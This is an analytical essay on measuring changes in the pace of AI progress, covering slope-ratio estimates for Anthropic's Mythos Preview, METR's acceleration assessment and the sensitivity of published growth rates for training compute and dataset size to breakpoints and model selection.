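A test with fewer false alarms needs a larger change or more time to detect one. In the 17-point ECI series, the standard error of the slope change in April 2024 is about 2.3 points a year. With the search-adjusted threshold of 9.4, the growth rate would have to rise by almost 9 points a year for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. That would slightly more than double a starting rate of 8.3 points a year, so the test would miss many smaller accelerations.

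Recent changes are even harder to detect. Suppose the trend had changed in August 2025, a little over three months before the last frontier point. Only two models set a record in that time. Even with the small errors typical of recent models, and a trend fitted only to models since April 2024, the standard error of the slope change would be about 7 points a year. An analyst who knew the date of the change in advance would still have only about an even chance of finding a doubling from 16 to 32 points a year statistically significant.

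## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of slope

Claims that progress sped up in the past few months often depend on a single record-breaking model. If that model scores well above the old trend line, an analyst can get almost any slope ratio by choosing how far back to put the breakpoint.

Suppose the old trend rises s points a year, and the newest model lands J points above it, Δt years after the breakpoint. The old trend would have gained sΔt points in that time, but scores have actually risen by sΔt + J. Dividing the actual gain by the expected gain gives

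slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (sΔt)

The table applies this to a model that lands 6 points above a trend of 14 points a year.

| Time since the breakpoint | Expected gain | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 14 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 28 | 34 | 1.2 |

The model and its score are the same in every row. Only the breakpoint moves.

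Later models can show whether the slope has changed. After a one-off jump, they follow a line parallel to the old one but J points higher, and the measured ratio falls towards 1 as Δt grows. After a lasting change of slope, the gap between the new models and the old line keeps widening.

An error in the last score has the same effect as a jump. Each point of error changes the ratio by 1 ÷ (sΔt), which is 0.43 after two months and 0.07 after a year. If a model is exactly on the old trend after two months, a score 2 points too high would give a ratio of 1.9, and a score 2 points too low would give 0.1.

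### The Mythos Preview estimates

Anthropic introduced its slope ratio in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It calculated AECI scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but fitted the trend only to its own record-setting models. The ratio ranges from 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview serves as the breakpoint.

In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the old trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. For a jump of this size, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, and 2.2 if it is at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before. A breakpoint six months before gives 1.86, the lowest ratio Anthropic reported. The formula doesn't exactly match the top of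 Anthropic's range, probably because each fit also re-estimates the old slope, but one high score is enough to explain most of the spread in the ratios.

The line fitted after the latest of the three breakpoints runs through only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are too few to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change of slope.

Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that it was relatively stable. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. Removing benchmarks can show whether Mythos Preview's high score comes from a few favourable ones. It can't show whether the next model will continue the new line, because it adds no models after the breakpoint.

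Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, so few of them could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these samples overlap so much, the error bars should probably be about twice as wide. Anthropic said that the choice of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty and that it did not know whether future models would stay on the new trend.

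Opus 4.7, the next model that could be used to test this, landed only 1.0 point above the old line. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it was not a frontier point and did not enter the slope ratio. Over such a short period, excluding it changes the ratio a lot. If both models counted equally and both came two months after the breakpoint, they would average 3.4 points above the line, and the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 3.6.

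Opus 4.7's score suggests that Mythos Preview's gain had not yet spread to Anthropic's other models. That fits a one-off jump, but it is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Mythos Preview had been in internal use only since February 24 and had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7.

A model can also be a jump relative to its developer's earlier models but on trend for the industry. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, but seemed to be on trend in a chart by the writer Ramez Naam. A commenter replied that both charts use the same Anthropic scores. Naam had converted them to the public ECI scale to compare the model with those of OpenAI and Google.

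### METR's estimate

The best way to tell a jump from a change of slope is to wait for more models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had about six more months of data, including scores for models Anthropic had not released.

METR estimates the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 at 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, in the executive summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR's broader judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

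The executive summary gives no reason for putting the breakpoint in October 2025 and no indication that the interval allows for that choice. One possible reason is that October 2025 was exactly a year before the assessment. A one-year window would suit a question about how much progress Anthropic makes in a year, and an analyst could choose it without looking at the scores. But October 2025 also falls just before Opus 4.5, around the time Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. If METR picked the date for that reason, the interval is too narrow unless its calculation repeated the search for a breakpoint.

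The jump formula shows roughly how much the breakpoint date matters. With an old slope of 14 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 over twelve months puts the latest model 12.6 points above the old line. The same gap gives a ratio of 2.35 if measured from February 2026 and 1.6 if measured from April 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x across alternative analyses. The published interval stops at 1.5x, so it doesn't cover all the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. A better range for the speed-up is 1.1x to 2.9x, or METR's own 1.3x to 3x.

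The baseline is another reason for caution, since METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true rate in that period was 20% higher than METR measured, the ratio of recent to earlier growth falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote a METR comparison that doesn't need a fitted slope but depends on the same period: Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

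### What the unreleased models add

The unreleased models strongly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists four of them, one from 2022 and three from 2026 that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio of AECI slopes from about 1.7x, in Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model, to METR's 1.9x. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but that figure may instead describe how much AI speeds up research, so it may not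 be comparable with the other two.

METR was right to include the unreleased models, because it wanted to know how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and release decisions can hide that. But including them can distort the slope if their dates mark a different stage of development from the released models' dates. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before publishing the model's system card. If a chart dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the unreleased models appear too early relative to the others.

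In a one-year window, moving the last model six weeks earlier raises a ratio of 1.7 to 1.9. None of the unreleased models that The Indian Express lists is from the baseline period, so inconsistent dating would affect only the newer part of the trend. This doesn't mean that METR mixed its dates, but anyone who refits the trend should date every model by the same event.

### A step at Mythos, or a steeper line

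The gap between Anthropic's models and the old trend line should change differently over time under each explanation. The table shows this gap in points, assuming an old slope of 14 points a year.

| What happened | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 6 points in April 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slope of 1.9x since October 2025, with no jump | 6.3 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| Jump of 6 points in April 2026, then a slope of 1.63x | 6 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

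In April, when Anthropic published its first slope ratios, the three explanations predicted almost the same score for Mythos Preview. By October, a jump alone predicted less than half the gap that a steady 1.9x slope predicted.

The third row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. Anthropic's scores on that chart have been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After a year, the newest models would be about 14 points above the old line, more than twice as far as Mythos Preview was in April. The gap has therefore kept growing, which counts against a jump without a change of slope. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also rises, to 1.63x the earlier rate. If the slope instead changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it rises to 1.69x the earlier rate.

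The ratio of 1.9 is weaker evidence against a jump than the widening gap is. The jump formula assumes that only the last model is above the line, but several models in METR's window are above it. Suppose a 6-point jump comes halfway through a year of evenly spaced models, and the true slope never changes. A hinge at the start of that year would give a ratio of 1.5, and a separate line for the year would give 1.6. So a jump alone could produce a ratio near the lower end of METR's interval.

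An analyst can estimate a jump and a change of slope together by adding a jump to the hinge:

y = a + bt + J·D + c·max(0, t − τ)

D is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 from then on, and J is the size of the jump. If c is near zero, that suggests a level shift, while J near zero suggests a hinge.

Estimates of the jump and the later slope tend to err in opposite directions. If the first few models after the breakpoint score high by luck, the fit makes the jump too large and the later slope too small. When the models are evenly spaced and the old line is precisely estimated, the correlation between the two errors is about −0.87. The data may therefore show clearly that scores are above the old trend, but not how much of the gain is a jump.

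A few months of data also give an imprecise estimate of the new slope. Suppose six models follow the jump over half a year, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is in the range of recent public ECI scores. The standard error of the new slope is then 4.2 points a year, or 0.3 in the slope ratio. An estimated ratio of 1.63 would have a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.2, which includes both almost no change in slope and more than a doubling.

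The explanations lead to forecasts that grow further apart with time. From October 2026 to October 2027, the AECI would rise by 14 points after a jump alone, 23 points after a jump and a slope of 1.63x, and 27 points with a slope of 1.9x. A forecast for the next year therefore depends on which explanation is right, but the last two fit the past year about equally well.

### Whether the new slope will last

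Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was close to the old line in April, but dprkay notes that Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line later in the year, so the gain didn't remain confined to the Mythos models. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend is steeper, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line.

Some of the Opus line's steepness must be temporary. It would soon cross the Mythos line if both trends continued, so one of them has to change. Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on outputs from the stronger Mythos models, a method called distillation. Closing a gap of about 5 points in half a year adds about 10 points a year to the Opus slope during that time, even if the best models improve no faster than before.

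Anthropic may also have been catching up with the rest of the industry. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's ratio fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make the later rise look too large, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a third explanation. On the public ECI, OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Reasoning training may have given both companies the same one-time increase in slope at different dates. If so, the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice. Anthropic's slope would still be steeper than before, but that would not be a sign that AI was improving AI ever faster.

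This argument is consistent with the 1.4x figure, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR based that conclusion partly on internal evidence that outsiders can't see.

dprkay suspects that the slope rose in stages, with progress about 1.5x as fast for much of 2026 and close to 2x only recently. METR similarly lists signs that some growth rates had risen again as a reason why its estimate may be too low. A hinge with one breakpoint would average these stages together. There are too few models to test this, and dprkay concedes that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

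METR also says that its benchmarks may be a poor guide to the speed of progress. The AECI concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, so it could overstate progress on messier work. But METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world impact. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores, which have the most influence on the new slope, are less certain.

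### Why a ratio of 2 matters to Anthropic

The slope ratio matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. One threshold in the policy is AI-driven research that compresses two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 2 is the natural test for this, but it can give both false positives and false negatives.

A one-off jump can meet the threshold in one year and not in the next. If the old slope was 14 points a year, a jump of 14 points on top of the usual growth would give Anthropic two years of progress in twelve months, even if its models then improved no faster than before. A jump of 6 points would give about 1.4 years of progress. If the slope doubled permanently, Anthropic would make two years of progress every year, and each year's risk report would go out of date much sooner.

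The ratio also measures all progress, whatever its cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total ratio is 1.9, the AI-driven part of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace of progress. METR's 95% interval includes 2.25, so we can't tell from its data whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold on this definition.

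In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because in daily use the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. The people behind the gains Anthropic could identify also attributed them to human research. Anthropic added that earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so a slope up to its release can't show what the model itself will contribute. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an effect roughly ten times as large.

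The Indian Express reports that, by the time of METR's assessment, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is still well below the roughly 40-fold gain that Anthropic's April calculation would require. Either the calculation understated how much progress a productivity gain produces, or AI is contributing less than METR thinks. The April survey and the later informal polls may also not be comparable.

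The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

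No capability index can distinguish a slope 1.97 times the old one from a slope twice the old one. If the old slope on the AECI was 14 points a year, the two differ by only 0.4 points after one year, which is less than the error in a typical model's score. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

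Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

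Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. A table of AECI scores with dates and error bars would let others fit a jump and a slope change themselves, and need not reveal how Anthropic achieved either.

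## Re-examining claims about training compute and dataset size

Anthropic's acceleration is too recent for anyone to know how long it will last. Claims about training compute go back to 2018, so years of later models are available to test them. Two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect most of the published rates.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than 11x a year. They fitted the trend to 15 models, from the image classifier AlexNet (September 2012) to the game-playing system AlphaZero (December 2017). They included models that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. A later addendum extended the data back to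 1959 and divided it into two eras, with compute doubling about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

The fitting window ended during a burst of unusually large training runs. The table shows the doubling time from AlexNet to each of four later models. The first three rows use OpenAI's estimates, and the last uses a comparison by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites this comparison.

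| Last model | Compute relative to AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 (December 2015) | 52x | 6.9 months |
| Google's Neural Machine Translation (September 2016) | 14,000x | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 300,000x | 3.4 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 450,000x | 4.9 months |

Fitting only the data through the end of 2015 would have halved the estimated growth rate. The second row also depends heavily on OpenAI's decision to multiply its estimate for Google's translation model by about 32, because Google had trained the production version on far more data than the version in its paper. Without that adjustment, the doubling time to September 2016 would be 5.5 months.

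If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used roughly 1/370 of that amount.

OpenAI's account of the period helps explain why the rate didn't last. It reported that until 2016, developers gained little from spreading a training run over more chips. New methods and specialized hardware then made larger runs practical, and a few companies quickly scaled up. A change like this can produce a large jump in compute without a lasting increase in the growth rate. OpenAI expected cost to slow the trend eventually, but cautioned against assuming that the trend would stop in the short term.

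Epoch AI found that since 2018, chips used in frontier training have become 1.4x faster each year, training runs 1.5x longer, and the number of chips per run 1.7x larger. With the same gains in speed and training time, developers would have needed over five times as many chips per run every year to sustain the earlier growth rate of more than 11x a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also called *AI and Compute*, concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the 2018 trend unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

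Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. But that comparison starts from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in OpenAI's data. Starting a window with an exceptionally large run makes growth look too slow, while having one near the end makes it look too fast.

The 2012 breakpoint has held up much better than the 3.4-month rate. With 123 models instead of OpenAI's 25, Sevilla and colleagues also found a much steeper trend in the deep-learning period. They saw no sudden change at any particular date, and the new era's doubling time was almost the same whether they started it in 2010 or 2012 (5.6 or 5.7 months). However, the slope increased much less than OpenAI's figures imply. OpenAI's change from a two-year doubling time to a 3.4-month one makes the slope 7 times as steep, whereas the 2022 estimates from Sevilla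 and colleagues give a ratio of 3.8 with the 2010 start and 3.4 with the 2012 start.

### A large-scale era defined by its outliers

Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a third era, arguing that a separate trend of very large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015, using about 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as the rest of the field. Training compute kept doubling every 5.7 months for ordinary models, but took 9.9 months to double for the large ones.

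The large models were first marked by eye on a plot. A moving threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above average log compute was then chosen because it automatically selected roughly the same models. The paper describes this as an intuitive decision that was justified afterwards.

Any set of models with ordinary scatter contains some that meet this rule. In a normal distribution, 22% of the points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. Sevilla and colleagues put 19 of their 79 models from 2016–2022 (24%) in the large-scale group.

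The gap between the groups doesn't show that they are distinct either. A single line through all 79 models explains only a third of the variation in log compute. If the models are spread evenly over the period, their standard deviation around that line must be about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Splitting a normal distribution of that width 0.76 standard deviations from its mean produces two groups whose averages are 2.6 orders of magnitude apart. A single broad distribution could therefore produce both the size of the large-scale group and its distance from the rest.

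The paper's own tables show how much the rate depends on the cut-off and the window:

| Group | Window | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, cut-off 0.76 | 2016–2022 | 20 | 10.3 months |
| Large-scale, cut-off 0.6 | 2016–2022 | 26 | 10.7 months |
| Large-scale, cut-off 0.54 | 2016–2022 | 32 | 11.6 months |
| Large-scale, as marked | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |
| Large-scale, as marked | December 2017–2022 | 15 | 8.7 months |
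| Record-setters | 2016–2022 | 7 | 8.5 months |
| Record-setters without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016–2022 | 9 | 7.5 months |

The cut-off matters little, as the paper says. But all three cut-offs take models from the top of the same cloud, so their agreement can't show that the cloud contains two trends. Leaving out the AlphaGo systems does more to close the gap with ordinary models. (The text of the paper puts the record-setters' doubling time at about a year when AlphaGo is included, which doesn't match the 8.5 months in its table.)

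Sevilla and colleagues defend the split by arguing that a single trend failed to predict compute after 2017, whereas two trends fit that period better. They also cite outside estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and that AlphaStar, a system that played the game StarCraft II, cost $12 million, which suggests that companies had begun to treat a few projects differently. This is their best argument because it relies on evidence other than the compute figures.

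The third argument is that, with large models excluded, ordinary models follow the same trend before and after 2016. The line for 2010–2016 ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, exactly where the later line for ordinary models begins. If the large models are included, the later line begins about three times higher. But given the scatter and the number of models, that difference is only about one standard error, so a single trend fits almost as well.

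The same paper shows how a few large runs at the end of a window change the fitted slope. To check OpenAI's result, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their larger dataset over the same period and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main problem. From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Yet over the two periods together it was 5.7 months, longer than in either period alone.

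Trend lines fitted separately to two periods don't have to meet. The line for the earlier period rises steeply towards the AlphaGo runs and ends at about 10²¹ operations. The later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 95% lower. Typical training compute surely didn't fall that much in December 2017. The large runs had pulled up the end of the earlier line, and breaking the series just after them hid the error.

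Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups, and that the slower large-scale trend might be noise. That trend's 10-month doubling time, or about 2.3x a year, soon proved too slow. It would have taken the largest training run from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to about 3 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵.

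### Epoch AI's 4–5x a year

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It summarized recent growth in training compute as 4–5x a year for both notable and frontier models. It also replaced its definition of large-scale models with the top-10 rule.

Under this rule, frontier growth slowed around 2018. A model with a break fits far better than a single line for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The growth rate after the break depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and on whether the two segments have to meet:

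| Data | Hinge | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.4x a year (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| Without them | 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x a year (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Epoch AI prefers the 4.2x estimate, which leaves out the AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, unlike most modern models. Excluding models for how they were trained is better than excluding them for where they fall on the plot, as a compute threshold does. But the breakpoint is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

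The slowdown also depends on the top-10 rule. Among all notable models, the single line has a better BIC score than the hinge, and the best-fitting hinge bends upwards, with growth rising to 5.6x a year after December 2018. If the top-10 rule became more selective mostly in the early years, as the database filled up, it exaggerated early growth and therefore the slowdown.

The upward bend among all notable models is no more certain. The growth rate after the bend has a 90% interval from 3.9x to 107,494x a year. The upper limit is implausibly high because the breakpoint falls as late as October 2023 in some bootstrap samples, leaving only a few months of models to fit the new slope. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of the break, but ten models released within a few months provide almost no information about a yearly rate. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

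Fitting windows that end or begin at other dates give a mixed picture:

| Models | Window | Growth in compute | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x a year | 2.7x to 3.8x |
| All notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x a year | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Top 10 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x a year | 5.9x to 8.0x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x a year | 3.1x to 7.3x |

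With only the data available when GPT-3 came out, a forecaster would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2x and 6.9x per year. Extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023, those rates give training compute of 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. The growth estimates converged on 4–5x per year later, as growth slowed among the largest models and picked up among the rest.

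The language-model estimate comes from fitting two line segments that meet in mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest systems in other fields. Two unconnected lines fit about equally well and give growth of 6.7x a year after the break, so Epoch AI allows for growth of up to 7x a year.

Training compute also grew at broadly similar rates across individual developers. For each company's largest models, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, with overlapping intervals. The agreement is only approximate because Epoch AI used different start dates for the three companies, between 2012 and 2017.

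Training compute for OpenAI's numbered GPT models appears to have grown much faster, at 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and has an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. GPT-5 then fell below the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier releases, but it used less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI could get better results from more training after pretraining, and it was under pressure to release quickly. An analyst who counted only the main GPT releases would have seen compute fall in 2025, although other developers were still starting larger runs.

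More recent estimates from Epoch AI are similar to the 2024 figure. Its breakdown of frontier growth gives 4.2x a year since 2018, with very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019. In September 2025, its *Data on AI Models* put growth among notable models since 2010 at 4.4x a year. For frontier language models since 2020, it now gives about 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

The largest known training run behind that last estimate is Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and released in July 2025. Training compute grew by an average of 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026. If the frontier had kept growing at 4–5x a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations or more should have appeared by then. Either growth stalled or developers didn't disclose their largest runs, and we can't determine which from the public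 data.

### Errors in recent compute estimates

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as prices, chip purchases and speed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

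*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov works through a revision that cuts his earlier estimate for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, by a factor of four. Anthropic had corrected a similar mistake before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had heard from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

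Older models often have published compute figures and newer ones don't, so the errors concentrate at the end of the window, where they tilt the slope. Suppose the estimates for the newest fraction f of evenly spaced models are all too high by δ on the log scale. In a window of T years, the fitted slope is then too steep by

(δ ÷ T) × 6f(1 − f)

The next table assumes that a fit gives growth of 5x a year and that all estimates from the last year of the window are three times too high.

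| Length of window | Fitted growth | Growth after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5x a year | 4.7x a year |
| 6 years | 5x a year | 4.3x a year |
| 3 years | 5x a year | 3.1x a year |
| 2 years | 5x a year | 2.2x a year |

A threefold error in the newest estimates hardly changes the estimated growth rate of training compute since 2010, but it could make growth appear to have accelerated over the past two years. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3, and Sevilla and colleagues expected most of theirs to be within a factor of 2. Both had far more published detail to work with than analysts of today's closed models have.

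Sevilla and colleagues allowed for these errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap sample. This widens the interval, but the random errors mostly cancel out, so it doesn't account for a shared bias in the newest estimates. To test for that, an analyst should divide all estimates of undisclosed values from the last year or two by 3 and refit, then multiply the original estimates by 3 and refit again.

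Errors can also change which models enter a frontier dataset. As with record-setting ECI scores, choosing the top 10 favours models whose estimates are too high, and this bias grows as developers disclose less.

Kaplan's statement doesn't show that frontier compute has stopped growing. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement also doesn't cover xAI, Google or OpenAI. It mainly implies that a model's ability or price is a poor guide to its training compute, partly because developers now get more from each operation. An analyst who infers compute from a model's apparent capability will mistake better methods for larger training runs.

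### Training dataset size

Estimated dataset growth rates vary even more with the choice of models. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an early study of more than 200 notable models, found that language datasets had grown 1.6x a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) and vision datasets 1.3x (0.1 orders of magnitude). Its language data went back to 1990. Epoch AI later published a rate of 3.7x a year for language models, without an uncertainty interval, alongside a table of models from September 2010 to August 2025.

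The table lists dataset sizes for 199 language models, including some that also handle images. A least-squares line through all of them gives the published 3.7x a year. Other windows on the same data give very different results:

| Window | Models | Growth in dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 to August 2025 | 199 | 3.7x a year |
| September 2010 to December 2017 | 45 | 0.8x a year |
| January 2018 to August 2025 | 154 | 5.7x a year |
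| January 2020 to August 2025 | 120 | 6.0x a year |
| January 2023 to August 2025 | 54 | 5.9x a year |
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 33 | 3.0x a year |

On this evidence, datasets shrank slightly until 2017, though the decline is well within the margin of error, and then grew at nearly 6x a year. A breakpoint search would almost certainly find a highly significant acceleration around 2018.

But most of that acceleration comes from a change in which models count as notable. In 2017, 10 of the 16 language models in the table had training sets of 2 million data points or fewer. Many of these were academic models trained on small standard text collections. No model released after 2020 had a training set that small. The median dataset grew from 2 million data points in 2017 to about 20 trillion in 2025, a ten-million-fold increase. The largest dataset grew only about 90-fold, from 390 billion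 data points in 2017 (for Google's translation model) to 36 trillion by April 2025.

The early study reported a shift around 2014–2015 after which small language datasets seemed to disappear, but warned that its small sample might have produced this pattern. The warning was justified, since the later table includes four models from 2016 and 2017 with 200,000 data points or fewer.

Record-setters avoid the problem of vanishing small models, but they make the trend very sensitive to its last point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has an estimated dataset of 150 trillion tokens, four times the previous record. Fitting the records with and without it gives these rates:

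| First record in the fit | Without gpt-oss-120b | With gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 1.7x a year | 1.8x a year |
| October 2020 | 2.0x a year | 2.2x a year |
| March 2023 | 2.7x a year | 3.6x a year |

The dataset size estimate for gpt-oss-120b is probably too high. It is close to the model's estimated compute divided by 6 times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses for each token, a calculation that assumes all the compute went into a single pass over the dataset. If OpenAI trained on some text repeatedly, or spent part of the compute on reinforcement learning, the dataset was smaller than this calculation implies. The estimate for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, is only 23 trillion.

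Dataset size should count repeated text only once, as Our World in Data (2026) explains in its notes on Epoch AI's figures. The unit also varies by type of data, since image datasets may be measured in pictures and text datasets in tokens. The language table includes several models trained on image-caption pairs, whose datasets look small next to those of text models only because the units differ.

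Growth of about 2x a year in the largest datasets is consistent with the compute trend. If developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, dataset size grows as the square root of compute, so 4.5x annual growth in compute implies about 2.1x annual growth in dataset size. This is only a rough check, because many developers now train smaller models on much more text than that rule implies.

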